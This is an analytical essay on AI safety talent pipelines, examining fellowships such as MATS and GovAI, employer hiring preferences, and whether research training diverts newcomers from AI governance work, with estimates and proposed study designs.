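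Employers who can't spare time for training also need to avoid bad hires, so interviewees put most weight on having worked with a candidate, or on a strong reference from a colleague they trusted. They considered this better evidence than credentials, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references were of little use to them because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

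MATS's selection data fit this account. In summer 2026, mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants with a referee from an AI safety organization and 7.2% of those without one, according to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* They ranked 4.4% of applicants with a referee from an industry outside AI. The reference itself may not explain the difference, because applicants with a referee in AI safety have usually worked in the field already. It is possible to get in without a referee in AI safety, since yeedrag got two offers with references from a professor and a manager at an insurance company.

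Low formal requirements can also mislead applicants about the competition. MATS requires no degree, but according to its *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, the share of applicants with a doctoral-level education rose from 20% to 28% over the four cohorts before summer 2026. The commentary there describes a trend toward fewer credentials, but the accompanying table contradicts this for those four cohorts.

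A fellowship gives a newcomer the trusted reference that employers want. MATS has an interest in that conclusion because it runs a fellowship, but Anthropic's hiring of its own fellows supports it. Interviewees disagreed about how long a fellowship should last as a trial. Some thought three months was too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people, though participants would finish less research.

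Agencies are slower because they usually have to hold a competition before they can hire one of their Horizon fellows. Trials alone don't explain the difference, since agencies also get to watch their fellows at work. The competition requirement is the explanation that best fits the cases. It accounts for why think tanks, which do governance work without government hiring rules, are fast, and why the British and American AI institutes asked for or used exemptions.

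### What policy newcomers lack

According to the MATS interviews, governance candidates mainly lack government experience. Many technically strong people don't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or how officials make policy in practice. They can learn some of this by reading, but it's much harder to learn from a book how to tell when a proposal has a chance, work with people who disagree, or judge when to compromise. Interviewees thought these social skills often separated successful policy candidates from good analysts who struggled.

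The governance advice should carry less weight than the findings about research. MATS held fewer governance interviews and doesn't give the number. If they made up a quarter of the total, the advice would come from about six people. Teichman's interviewees also included funders and think tank staff, who may not look for the same things as a ministry hiring a junior adviser.

The finding may explain why policy can feel closed to newcomers even where the rules allow them in. Employers want government experience, which newcomers can mostly get only by working in government. Research has a similar problem with trusted references, but its many fellowships give people a way around it, as placement fellowships do in policy. Interviewees recommended placing more trainees directly in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks, which they considered far more valuable than policy projects that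 trainees complete on their own.

### Whether AI is closing the junior research route

A newcomer to research now also has to compete with AI. Some teams at the leading AI companies told MATS that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, as AI agents took over building whole software features. Senior engineers got more out of these agents than junior ones because they noticed and corrected badly designed code. Juniors often accepted it, which left tangled code that somebody had to rewrite.

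Organizations expected to need fewer junior staff for technical execution within two to five years. They still strongly preferred what MATS calls "iterators", who quickly run experiments on an existing research agenda, but most of the technical organizations expected "connectors", who start new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years. This is bad for a typical fellow, because most newcomers learn by running experiments on a mentor's agenda.

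These were forecasts, and a reader asked whether anyone had checked the 2024 report's predictions. MATS hadn't formally done so, but replied that the companies still wanted iterators and now looked for ones with exceptional judgment about which experiments to run, because they expected AI to replace much of iterators' work in a few years. AI has improved a great deal since the interviews, so the change could easily come sooner than the interviewees thought.

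Evidence from 2026 shows no sign that the training programs are closing. MATS and Anthropic have expanded theirs, and Anthropic still hires people straight from training. Pivotal's guide, in a reply to a reader, estimated that acceptance rates across AI safety programs had stayed roughly constant for about two years because the number of places had grown with the number of applicants. Pivotal's own places rose from 15 in 2024 to 38 in 2025.

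The step from training to a job looks less secure. ARENA's winter 2026 round ended with no confirmed full-time safety jobs, the share of MATS alumni working in the field has slipped, and MATS and Anthropic have both started residencies for more experienced people. AI reducing the demand for juniors could explain all of this, but so could programs training people faster than a small number of supervisors can absorb them. These figures aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

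Someone who joins MATS in summer 2027 and takes a full-year extension will be looking for a job around September 2028, during the period when the interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall. This expected fall is a reason to choose a mentor who lets fellows help decide what to study, and to take a good job offer over a longer extension. It also makes several years of preparation, such as a PhD done only to enter the field, much riskier than in 2022.

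Policy may not be much safer for juniors, who spend much of their time summarizing research and drafting memos, which AI models also do well. The interviewees expected people skills and the ability to turn technical findings into action to become more valuable, especially in governance. That would favor a Senate aide who can persuade a reluctant committee colleague, but it would do little to protect an analyst who mainly writes summaries.

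## Whether the research route takes people from governance: the evidence

Research fellowships are numerous, well funded and easy to find, so they may attract people who would otherwise have worked on AI governance. No published study seems to have measured how often this happens. The indirect evidence makes a very large loss to governance unlikely, but a smaller one could easily have gone unnoticed.

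### What would count as diversion

Diversion happens when someone enters technical research who would otherwise have entered governance work. Suppose 100 fellows from a research program become alignment researchers. Without the program, 50 of them would have found another way into research, 45 would have stayed in software or academia, and five would have gone into governance, so the diversion rate is 5%. Some of the 45 might have been excellent at policy, but they don't count as diverted because they wouldn't have gone into governance without the program.

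Asking the 100 what they would otherwise have done takes little effort, but someone who has spent two years on interpretability may not remember how seriously they once considered a policy job.

A person diverted to research isn't always a loss to governance either. Thomas-Walters (2026) argues in *Do AI safety talent programmes work* that a training program adds to the field only if its alumni wouldn't have got there anyway and nobody equally good would have filled their jobs. By the same reasoning, governance loses nothing if a would-be policy analyst joins MATS and an equally good applicant takes the policy job. GovAI turns away nearly everyone who applies, so somebody will nearly always take the place, and the loss to governance depends on how much worse that person is at the job.

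Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited 17 training programs, including MATS, Anthropic's fellowship, ARENA, LASR Labs and Horizon. None had published a comparison group or followed up the applicants it rejected. The audit was about whether alumni would have entered AI safety without the program. Which part of the field they would have entered is harder to determine, so programs that haven't studied the first question probably haven't studied this one either.

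Relevant unpublished work may exist. In reply to the audit, Ryan Kidd of MATS said that Coefficient Giving had done several detailed evaluations of MATS but hadn't released them. He didn't say whether any of them covered governance.

### Where 647 fellows went

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, by Christopher Clay, has the largest set of career records, taken from the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships. The set covers both fields, with 218 people from MATS and 118 from GovAI. About 80% still worked in AI safety, but Clay produced that figure quickly, using AI tools and personal judgment, and had no formal definition of working in AI safety.

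Even an exact figure wouldn't show how many people the research route takes from governance, because "AI safety" here includes governance. A policy graduate who became an interpretability researcher counts toward the 80%, and so does one who stayed in policy.

In reply to a reader, Clay estimated that about 4.5% of the fellows, or around 30 people, worked outside the safety teams at the companies building the most advanced AI. If they are making models more capable, both alignment research and governance may have lost them. But Clay excluded only people explicitly on safety teams, so the 30 could include some who work on policy at these companies.

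Moves between programs are more relevant. Clay listed the ten pairs of programs with the most people going directly from one to the other, in either direction:

| Type of pair | Programs | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| Both technical | MATS–SPAR 13, MATS–AI Safety Camp 9, MATS–ARENA 7, Apart–SPAR 5 | 34 |
| Governance side | GovAI–ERA 13, GovAI–IAPS 9, GovAI–Talos 7, GovAI–Pivotal 4 | 33 |
| Possibly across fields | MATS–ERA 6, MATS–Talos 4 | 10 |

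Talos prepares people for EU policy work, so the four moves between Talos and MATS are the clearest cases of changing fields. ERA also takes technical researchers, so some of the people who did both ERA and MATS may never have changed fields. The list would include MATS and GovAI, the two largest groups in the data, as a pair if five people had moved between them, so at most four did.

People therefore seem to rarely change fields once they have started, but most diversion would happen earlier. A student who is torn between the two fields, sees a MATS deadline first and never applies to GovAI would look the same in this data as someone who always wanted to do research. People also tend to leave less prestigious programs off their LinkedIn profiles, which hides some early attempts at the other field.

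### Governance has grown too

If research were taking large numbers of people from governance, governance organizations should have had trouble growing. One analyst estimated that the field's full-time technical staff doubled from about 300 in 2022 to about 600 in 2025, while its non-technical staff, who mostly do policy research, advocacy and government work, grew fivefold from about 100 to about 500. By these estimates, the non-technical share rose from 25% to 45%.

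Some of that growth may come from better counting. The analyst used an AI search tool to find organizations, visited their websites, and guessed how many staff at each worked on AI safety. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence objected that the center was listed as having 25 people when perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. The European AI Office is listed as having 50, a tenth of the non-technical total. On the technical side, an academic complained that the count missed university researchers who don't use the label "AI safety".

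The analyst's lists give the year each organization started, which allows a stricter comparison. This comparison assumes that organizations started in 2022 or earlier haven't grown and that the 2022 estimate missed many of their staff, so it counts only the staff of newer organizations as growth.

| | Technical | Non-technical |
|---|---|---|
| Staff in 2025 at organizations started by 2022 | 377 | 294 |
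| Staff in 2025 at organizations started since | 243 | 195 |
| Growth, if the older organizations haven't grown | 64% | 66% |

The assumption is too pessimistic, since GovAI, for one, has clearly expanded. Even under that assumption, the non-technical side grew about as fast as the technical side. The analyst also found 45 researchers on Google Scholar who listed AI governance as an interest in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025, which suggests real growth, although some of them may have been doing the same work before they added the label.

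Both totals could still be far too low. In *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* (2026), Kairos and Constellation, two organizations that run training programs, say a few thousand researchers work in AI safety. Their figure includes policy researchers, but it is hard to reconcile with a count of about 1,100 people across the whole field a year earlier.

A field can lose people to another even while it grows. If 50 of the new technical researchers would otherwise have gone into governance, governance might have had 550 staff in 2025 instead of 500, and the loss would not be visible in the headcount. It might equally have had the same 500, because donors and governments decide how many policy posts to fund and most posts attract plenty of applicants. In that case, diversion would have changed only who got the jobs, which headcounts don't measure.

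### What fellows and organizers say

One former MATS fellow comes close to describing diversion from governance. In its 2024 alumni survey, MATS asked alumni whether the program had harmed any of their career outcomes. The fellow answered that they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without MATS, and was less than 70% confident that the change was for the better. They didn't say what they would have done instead, which could as easily have been a software job or a degree in another subject as policy work.

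Other alumni were heading toward governance. One wanted to continue working on AI policy in the US government. Another was thinking of moving into governance because so few people there had technical experience. A third planned to finish a research project and then decide whether to stay in technical work at all. If people like these do move, the research route supplies governance with staff who understand how AI models work, and some of them might never have considered policy before MATS. (Some may have planned on policy all along, since MATS also has policy mentors.)

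The survey also found that 30% of alumni would have joined MATS for no stipend. Thomas-Walters takes this to mean that many fellows would have reached alignment research anyway, which would mean they weren't diverted from governance. That reading seems a little strong, because the other 70% wanted some pay, and because a person can badly want a place at MATS and still be undecided about their long-term career.

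*AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* makes the broadest claim about undecided people. Kairos and Constellation write that research fellowships are much better at "funneling" people who are open to several careers toward research than at producing researchers who are open to other careers. They draw on two years of running training programs and conversations with about 30 senior people, but they call this observation anecdotal.

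Their explanation is plausible. Young people may choose research because they can see how to begin. The steps run from an introductory course through ARENA and SPAR to MATS and a junior job, while people with other strengths have to find a way in through personal contacts.

However, Kairos and Constellation compare research with jobs such as program manager, chief of staff and founder. They count policy researchers as researchers, so someone who goes from a university group to GovAI has also gone into research. The same article announced their new program for generalists, which gave them a reason to stress the shortage. Their argument would apply to governance only if governance also lacked visible first steps. GovAI, IAPS and Horizon now offer them, though GovAI and IAPS are much harder to get into than MATS.

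### Whether slow hiring and low pay drive people away

People can end up in research instead of governance without deliberately choosing between the two. Someone might apply for both a research fellowship and a government post, hear back from the fellowship first, and take it because they need the income. Nobody seems to have studied whether this happens among people who want to work on AI safety, but there is good evidence that other public employers lose applicants by hiring slowly.

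*Missed Opportunities* (Levin and Quinn, 2003) examined hiring in four American urban school districts for the New Teacher Project. All four had hundreds more applicants than vacancies, according to City Limits, but they waited until late summer to make offers. By then, 30% to 60% of applicants had withdrawn, and more than half of those cited the late timing. Education Week (2003) reported that in one district, the applicants who withdrew had better grades than those it hired and were 40% more likely to have a degree in their teaching field.

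This weakens the idea that governance can spare a few people because so many apply. The strongest applicants usually have the most offers, so they may leave first, and the remaining applicants won't be as good. The comparison is limited, though, because many of the teachers who withdrew probably taught somewhere else. Similarly, a policy graduate who gives up on the Commerce Department may go to a think tank, in which case the government loses an official but she still works in governance.

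Delay also puts off people who strongly want to serve. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, ran a survey and focus groups among people interested in national security careers for its report *The Future of Civilians in National Security*. One participant who had studied abroad on government fellowships spent more than two years getting hired. When the researchers asked 122 people to choose between a federal job they cared about and similar private work at twice the salary, the group split evenly. In discussions, some who chose the private job said money wasn't their only reason, because a security clearance could delay the start of a federal job by years.

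Making the application process easier seems to help. The People Lab's *Does simplifying application processes improve recruitment efforts in the public sector?* covers four years of applications to the Los Angeles police. More applicants stayed in the process after the department simplified a form and sped up its tests. Other things may have changed at the same time, but the researchers also randomly chose some applicants to receive a text message and a clearer email, and those applicants got further too. However, when the department dropped a preliminary background form, more unqualified applicants stayed in the process.

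Pay also affects recruitment. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2012) studied a recruitment drive in Mexico that offered different salaries in different places. Higher pay attracted applicants with higher measured intelligence, with no sign that they were less motivated to serve the public. The estimated elasticity of labor supply was about 2, so a 10% higher wage would raise the number of people willing to take the job by roughly 20%. It would be unwise to apply that exact number to AI researchers in Washington, but the finding supports the British decision to pay technical staff at the AI Security Institute well above the usual civil service rate.

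Pay and delay probably matter more when people choose between an agency and an AI company than when they choose between fellowships. GovAI's Washington fellowship pays about as much as MATS and can be quicker, so someone who picks MATS must usually have another reason, such as preferring the work or having a better chance of getting in.

Government has other disadvantages among AI specialists. *Career Preferences of AI Talent* (Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2020) surveyed 254 people with recent AI doctorates from leading American universities. (Zwetsloot later co-founded Horizon.) Only 31% would consider a government job, compared with 75% for academia and 68% for a large company. They rated government lowest of all employers for professional growth, colleagues and the freedom to pursue their own research, which were among the things they cared about most. Fewer than one in five had heard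 from a recruiter about a government or nonprofit job. The survey didn't cover hiring speed, only 11% of the people contacted completed it, and it ended in January 2020, long before the current interest in AI policy.

Stanford professor Ho (2024) put the share of AI PhDs entering public service at less than 1%. If research fellows were like other AI specialists, hardly any would have become officials anyway. But people who apply to MATS or Anthropic's fellowship are unusually worried about AI, and governance includes think tanks as well as government, so the share who would otherwise have gone into governance is probably higher.

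Some students don't know that AI policy jobs exist, so the research route isn't what diverts them from those jobs. MissionSquare Research Institute surveyed students in computer science, accounting, criminal justice, engineering and nursing, and found that 51% had at least some interest in public-sector work. Computer science and accounting students were the least likely to know about public jobs in their own fields.

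### How many people a small diversion rate would involve

Kairos and Constellation expected between 2,000 and 2,500 people to go through research fellowships in 2026. Governance programs may turn out about 500 people a year, to judge by the rough "mid-hundreds" guess for that year. About 60% of GovAI's alumni have longer-term governance jobs a year later, and if that holds for every governance program, the 500 would become about 300 new governance staff. The diversion rates below are invented, because nobody knows the real one:

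| Research fellows diverted | Number of people | Compared with 500 governance fellows | Compared with 300 new governance staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20–25 | 4–5% | 7–8% |
| 5% | 100–125 | 20–25% | 33–42% |
| 10% | 200–250 | 40–50% | 67–83% |

The last column is the fairest comparison because a diverted person is defined as someone who would otherwise have ended up working in governance. If 5% of research fellows were diverted, the other 95% would either be where they would have been anyway or be in research instead of an unrelated job. Governance would still lose the equivalent of a third or more of the people its own programs supply.

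These numbers are probably too high. The research total includes fellows at GovAI and IAPS, who do policy research. Even if it included all 500 governance fellows, 5% of the remaining 1,500 to 2,000 would be 75 to 100 people. The overlap must be smaller, because Kairos and Constellation count Horizon and Talos separately, among about 300 fellows in non-research programs. The research total also includes part-time and online programs such as SPAR, which are less likely to change someone's career. Some people also do two fellowships, so there are fewer people than places.

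A diversion rate of 5% also requires that enough of the fellows interested in governance would have succeeded in entering it. If 20% of research fellows would otherwise have tried, a quarter of them would have had to succeed. If only one in 20 had succeeded, the diversion rate would be 1%. GovAI and IAPS accept around one in 200 applicants, which suggests a low rate of success, although people good enough for a selective research program would do better than the average applicant and could try other routes.

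### How to find out

The most promising study would compare people who barely got into a research program with people who barely missed. Many programs score their applicants, and those just above the cutoff are much like those just below it, so if their careers later differ, the program is the likely reason. Thomas-Walters proposes this method, called a regression discontinuity design, for AI safety programs and notes that academics have already used similar designs to study a startup accelerator and early-career grants.

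Thomas-Walters would check who was working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision. To measure diversion, the researchers would also need to record which field each person worked in. The results might look like this:

| Work after 18 months | Just got in | Just missed |
|---|---|---|
| Technical alignment research | 60% | 40% |
| AI governance | 5% | 10% |
| Anything else | 35% | 50% |

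In this made-up example, the program raised the share in technical research by 20 percentage points. Five of those points, a quarter of the increase, came from governance, and the other 15 came from elsewhere. If the governance share were 10% in both groups, the program would have diverted no one from governance, on net, among people near the cutoff.

A difference of five points is hard to detect. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

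n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the governance shares in the two groups. The multiplier, 7.84, gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of finding one that isn't there. With shares of 5% and 10%, n is about 430. MATS's offers and waiting list for summer 2026 totaled fewer than 200 people, so several programs would have to pool their records. A full discontinuity analysis would need more people than this simple comparison.

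MATS also lacks a clean cutoff between accepted and rejected applicants. Applicants need a minimum score to reach the mentors, who make the final choice. Mentors ranked almost none of the people who only just cleared that score, according to MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, so the groups just above and just below it would both consist almost entirely of rejected applicants. Comparing people who got offers with people who stayed on the waiting list would make more sense.

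A bigger problem is that rejected applicants can go elsewhere. Someone who narrowly misses MATS may do LASR Labs three months later and become an alignment researcher anyway. The comparison would then show no diversion by MATS, even if research fellowships as a whole had drawn that person away from policy. Researchers could reduce this problem by following people rejected by every research program they applied to in a given year, but those people would probably be weaker candidates, so the comparison would be less fair.

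The most informative applicants are those who were undecided between governance and technical research. MATS has already asked applicants about their research interests, with AI governance as one of the options, so a study could focus on people who chose both governance and a technical subject. It could also check how many people who narrowly missed a place at GovAI went into technical research. Asking when each offer arrived would help separate the effect of speed from a preference for the work.

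Readers of the audit also objected that a few exceptional fellows, far from the cutoff, may account for most of a program's value. Thomas-Walters replied that such people would probably have entered the field without help. That is a reasonable answer about whether a program adds people to AI safety, but a weaker one about whether it diverts them from governance. Exceptional applicants could have succeeded in either technical research or governance, so this study would leave out the people whose choice between the two may be most open.

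The practical obstacles are smaller. Researchers could find most applicants' later jobs on LinkedIn without a survey, although some national security staff may not list their jobs there, which would make governance work look less common than it is. Programs collected the scores to select people, so they would need applicants' consent or another legal basis to reuse them. Readers also recommended publishing the definitions in advance and having someone classify the jobs without knowing which applicants had been accepted.

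One reader suggested going further and choosing some fellows by lottery. Kidd objected that MATS's mentors are volunteers who want to pick their own fellows, and that MATS can't accept a weaker cohort when AI may match human abilities within a few years. Thomas-Walters answered that the cutoff study doesn't need a lottery, because the programs already have the records. ML4Good, which trains people in AI safety, published its own impact assessment after reading the audit and aims to include a comparison group for its next cohort. It could test for diversion with very little extra work by recording which rejected applicants went into governance.

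## Whether more people should be steered toward governance

Research training could leave the field with too many researchers even if it takes very few people from governance. Christopher Clay, who compiled the career records of 647 fellows, argued in 2025 that the field has too many. Clay had spent about 30 hours on the question and rated most steps of the argument at medium confidence or a little lower. Clay also had personal experience of the problem, having finished a selective fellowship for people not yet at university and then spent six months applying to other programs without success.

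### Most programs train researchers

Clay counted more than 20 full-time fellowships and knew of only three for people who didn't want to do research. None of the three accepted more than 2% of applicants. In April 2026, the training organizations Kairos and Constellation counted about 20 fellowships for researchers and seven for everyone else.

Clay thinks newcomers who see mostly research fellowships conclude that research is the only way in. Thousands apply for the fellowships every year, while very few write to organizations offering other kinds of help. Fellows then have an advantage in later applications, even for jobs that involve no research. Clay imagines two candidates for a senior management post. One did MATS, became a researcher and then managed other researchers. The other has an MBA and managed people at a technology company before discovering AI safety in mid-career. Clay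 thinks many employers would see the first as more committed to the cause, although MATS was an ordinary step in a research career.

Clay, like Kairos and Constellation, counts policy researchers as researchers. Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) lists 15 to 20 governance fellowships, so governance as a whole is fairly well supplied with programs. Clay's case is therefore stronger for sending people into advocacy, political offices and jobs running organizations.

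The imbalance may have a sensible reason. One of Clay's readers suggested that a beginner's bad research mostly wastes a mentor's time, while bad operations work can damage an organization. Clay had heard the same from employers. The worry applies at least as much to politics, where a senator can repeat a beginner's mistake in a speech.

### Rejected researchers who might be outstanding at policy

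Clay thinks it reasonable to expect that somebody at the 94th percentile for research, who would just miss a fellowship, could be at the 99th percentile for government or advocacy work. How likely that is depends on how closely the two abilities go together. If both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r, the chance is:

p = 1 − Φ((2.33 − 1.55r) ÷ √(1 − r²))

Φ(x) is the share of people who score less than x standard deviations above the average. The 94th percentile is 1.55 standard deviations above the average, and the 99th is 2.33. Nobody seems to have measured r, so the table includes several values. The last column is for a hypothetical program that gets 1,000 applications and accepts the 50 best researchers.

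| Correlation between research and policy ability | Chance that a 94th-percentile researcher is in the top 1% at policy | Of the 10 applicants best at policy, number the program rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9 or 10 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 8 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 6 |
| 0.7 | 4% | 4 |

Clay's claim is almost certainly wrong about any one person, since the chance stays at around 4% or less, but it holds up much better for the pool as a whole. Unless research and policy ability are very closely related, a research program turns away about half or more of its applicants with the most talent for policy. In the third row, however, only six of the 950 rejected applicants have that talent, and a research test won't identify them. Telling all 950 to try governance would also encourage 944 weaker candidates, so it would make more sense to give everyone a short policy exercise and encourage the few who do well.

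Policy work also puts off some able people. 80,000 Hours describes Washington as heavy on networking, status and influence, and advises people who find this draining to consider research or technical governance instead. A coding test or research plan would reveal very little about a person's sense of political timing or willingness to compromise.

### Which skills an employer can teach

Clay also cited a survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism, who considered leadership, policy expertise and media engagement the most valuable skills to recruit for. Clay classed all the top seven skills as management or communications. A reader replied that leadership and policy expertise are neither, and that quite a lot of effort already goes into training policy people. The reader thought there was no similar effort for leadership mainly because nobody knows how to teach it. Zurek, discussing what appears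 to be the same survey, wasn't sure how far its results apply to AI safety.

Another commenter, who had done a lot of hiring, would choose the candidate from MATS given only Clay's two descriptions. (The archived discussion doesn't show commenters' names.) They said they had taught technical people to be adequate managers, but couldn't teach the MBA enough technical understanding to set a team's priorities. They gave commitment little weight because candidates who cared about the work could nearly always show it. Somebody, apparently Clay, replied that the comment had changed their mind.

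The same commenter partly agreed with Clay, saying that employers know what MATS is and what doing well there looks like. The commenter could think of four people they had hired who looked less committed on paper than either of Clay's candidates, and thought they might have missed two or three of them if the résumé reader hadn't understood what made them stand out. Former fellows therefore seem to have an advantage, though it may come more from employers' familiarity with MATS than from apparent commitment.

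A former British civil servant who now does mathematics research agreed that technical people can learn to lead if they get gradually bigger responsibilities and honest feedback. They had once taught mathematics to non-technical people at an effective altruist organization, and every student dropped out. They wanted to see a working example before trying again.

One failed class is weak evidence, and both replies are about leading technical teams, which Senate aides don't have to do. Still, technologists do seem to be able to move into junior policy posts more easily than policy staff can move into technical work. TechCongress gives technologists three weeks of orientation before they look for a congressional office, and three weeks wouldn't be enough to train a congressional aide as a machine-learning engineer. This is much less true of senior posts, because an engineer would need years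 in politics to become an experienced political operator. According to Zurek, unpublished data suggest that governance organizations need such operators, as well as people who combine technical and policy knowledge.

### Trevor Levin's change of mind

The advice has already reversed once. In June 2022 Trevor Levin, then a student organizer at Harvard, published *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research* under the name tlevin ("EAs" are effective altruists). Levin thought that only 100 to 200 people worked full-time on technical safety and that many capable students had ruled themselves out without trying it. Levin argued that these students should spend a few months finding out whether they were good at it, and stop if they were bored and miserable.

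The argument rested on comparing the value of the two fields. For example, someone who could add 0.1% to the world's good policy work, but only 0.01% to its technical safety research, would still do more good in research if that field's work as a whole were more than ten times as valuable as the policy work. Levin believed that careers differed very widely in value, so people should start with the most valuable one and move down the list only when they had good evidence that they were unsuited to it.

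In May 2023, less than a year later, Levin added a note withdrawing the conclusion. Levin now thought that most people early in their careers should try to contribute to AI governance, through research, policy work, advocacy or something else, unless they had outstanding talent for alignment research or a very strong fit with another job. Levin still stood by much of the reasoning, but changed the conclusion because governance now looked more tractable and alignment research less so.

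Levin joined Coefficient Giving's AI governance team the following month, according to its staff page *Trevor Levin*, and now helps decide which US policy work it funds. The job gives Levin a close view of the field and a professional stake in it. In a later discussion, tlevin called Horizon's record of placing fellows "objectively strong", but admitted that the other half of the assessment, how good the fellows are, relied on private judgments that readers couldn't check.

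By March 2026 Levin was supporting a call for more people to build up the field, because many projects lacked a founder or a couple of good employees. Some of those projects are in governance, so this is consistent with the 2023 note. But within four years, the same well-informed person had emphasized research, then governance, then building organizations. Someone who began a PhD in 2022 only because of the original advice would have been one year into the degree when Levin withdrew that advice. Because advice can change this quickly, people have reason to choose work that leaves other routes open and to give a good deal of weight to what they are good at.

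### The shortage of generalists

Kairos and Constellation think the most serious shortage is of generalists, such as program managers and founders. They report that research posts often attract dozens of qualified applicants. Other posts may attract hundreds of applications, but only zero to five from people with the necessary ability, commitment and knowledge of AI safety.

They claim that generalists are harder to find than researchers, not that a generalist does more good. They also believe there are now more good technical and policy ideas than people able to carry them out in governments and companies. This is a reason to train people to get policies passed and enforced, but little reason to train more people to write policy reports.

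Some of the shortage may come from what employers ask for, since those who insist that a program manager already know the field well will find few candidates. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that talent is already arriving, and its interviews included 18 experienced professionals making serious efforts to join the field. Zurek describes a choice between committed juniors and experienced outsiders who don't share the mission. A reader of Zurek's review pointed out that environmental, labor and religious movements have employed organizers for generations, and suggested that AI safety hadn't looked hard enough.

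For some jobs, though, too few people apply. Coefficient Giving extended the deadline for a grantmaking post to May 24, 2026 because it hadn't received enough applications, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*.

Nobody can say with confidence whether generalists are scarcer than policy staff. Zurek found almost no current public information about what governance organizations need. 80,000 Hours says that policy organizations have far more openings for technically skilled people than they have qualified candidates, but it gives no count. That could be true even though GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025, if few of the applicants had the right skills. Encouraging thousands more unprepared people to apply to GovAI would mainly add to its reviewers' workload.

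### Asya Bergal's case for building the field

Asya Bergal works on the team at Coefficient Giving that funds training programs, student groups and events. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), Bergal argues that many of the people large safety organizations are now hiring would do more good by founding or helping to start organizations that bring others into the field. The employers listed include Anthropic's safety teams and Redwood Research, as well as GovAI, RAND and the UK's AI Security Institute. If Bergal is right, some of the people now being hired for governance work should also start or help start such organizations instead.

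The basic argument is that a person who persuades one equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety almost doubles their own lifetime contribution. Bergal's evidence that people can be persuaded comes mainly from a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Asked for the four biggest influences on their careers, 60% named at least one program or organization that Bergal's team was funding. A quarter named a university group and 20% named 80,000 Hours. Only 2% named MATS, which was still new.

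Bergal acknowledges weaknesses in this survey. The team found some respondents through the organizations it was evaluating, and people answering a funder's questions may think first of what the funder paid for. The survey also left out everyone who attended a university group but chose another career. It shows that these programs mattered to people who stayed, but not how many people a new program would bring in.

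Levin raised a different objection to the same reasoning in 2022. For spending 5% of a career on recruiting to be worthwhile, the recruits must together achieve at least 5% as much as the recruiter would in a full career. Even three recruits might fall short of that if the recruiter is exceptional at the work, because a few people may account for most of a field's achievements. Recruiting may also take up a year at the height of a career, when the recruiter would have been most productive.

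Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, was positive about field-building but didn't know how many of the new employees Bergal had in mind could do it. He said that those who could should strongly consider it. His doubt matters because starting an organization takes initiative and social skill that a good junior analyst may not have. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, also thought the field did too little of this work, but he suggested that researchers spend more time helping with it, which wouldn't require anyone to leave a research or policy post.

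In Bergal's experience, many people begin useful work within a year of getting involved, so there is still time to recruit. One reader objected that perhaps half of the people who start in AI safety over the next year would never catch up with AI systems at research, but accepted that this applied much less to policy and communications. If the reader is right about research, recruiters should steer more of their recruits toward policy.

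### Research first, policy later

A newcomer who can't decide between research and policy might train in research first and move to policy later. 80,000 Hours says that most of the skills useful for safety research also help in technical governance, including programming, quantitative reasoning and reading machine-learning papers. Many policy jobs require less technical skill. People in Washington often place a high value on a computer science bachelor's degree, even though its holder may consider it modest, and explaining ideas clearly can matter more than working at the research frontier.

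MATS's interviewees found that many technically strong candidates lacked knowledge of government, which research training doesn't supply. Long preparation in research can even be a poor use of time for a future official. After a reader objected, Levin amended the 2022 post to say that months of studying machine learning alone could set back a policy career, although a technical degree might help.

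A different reader of Levin's post estimated the cost of delay. The model assumed a 5% chance each year that AI would make all later efforts pointless, and a person whose productivity grew by 30% a year up to a limit. Under those assumptions, starting a year later cost 6.6% of the person's lifetime impact, so a year of preparation was worthwhile if it made their later work about 7% better. With an annual chance of 20%, the same delay would cost at least 20%, because every piece of work would have a 20% lower chance of happening in time. (The calculation treats the year as pure preparation. Useful research done during it would offset some of the cost.)

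The pay cut also depends on when someone moves. A fellow on a MATS extension receives the equivalent of $92,160 a year. If they have three years of full-time work experience, they would get a raise by joining Horizon, which pays $130,000. Someone earning the $350,000 minimum for Anthropic's Residency would take a 63% pay cut to join Horizon. Researchers who intend to switch should therefore probably do it early, before they have a mortgage and shares that depend on the higher salary. Few fellows seem to switch between the fields, so those who vaguely plan to do policy later may never do it.

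Some jobs let technical people contribute to governance without leaving technical work. In *Reflections on AISI*, an outgoing research director at the UK's AI Security Institute recommends it to people early in their careers as a place to do advanced technical safety research for the public, with excellent mentors. That is partly a recruiting pitch, but the job does combine technical research with government work. *Building technology to drive AI governance* proposes that technical people build tools for measuring AI systems and making safeguards cheaper. The idea is that regulators can't enforce a requirement if they can't measure compliance, so for now such tools may do more good than either alignment research or direct policy work. An engineer who dislikes meetings might find this a much better way to help governance than a job in Congress.

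### Facts, forecasts and values

Better records could settle several of these disagreements. Governance organizations could publish how many qualified people apply for each post. Training programs could give some rejected applicants a policy exercise and see who does well. Employers could compare how former researchers and experienced managers perform in the same job, which would test the reply that persuaded Clay.

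Whether governments lack good ideas or the will to use them is also a factual question, and the answer may vary by policy. Kairos and Constellation believe that political will and coordination are scarcer than good ideas. 80,000 Hours points to chip exports, where Congress largely agrees on the goal. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to close a loophole that let companies use restricted chips remotely. The harder problem is writing a rule that works, so chip controls need more engineers, while proposals that few politicians support need advocates.

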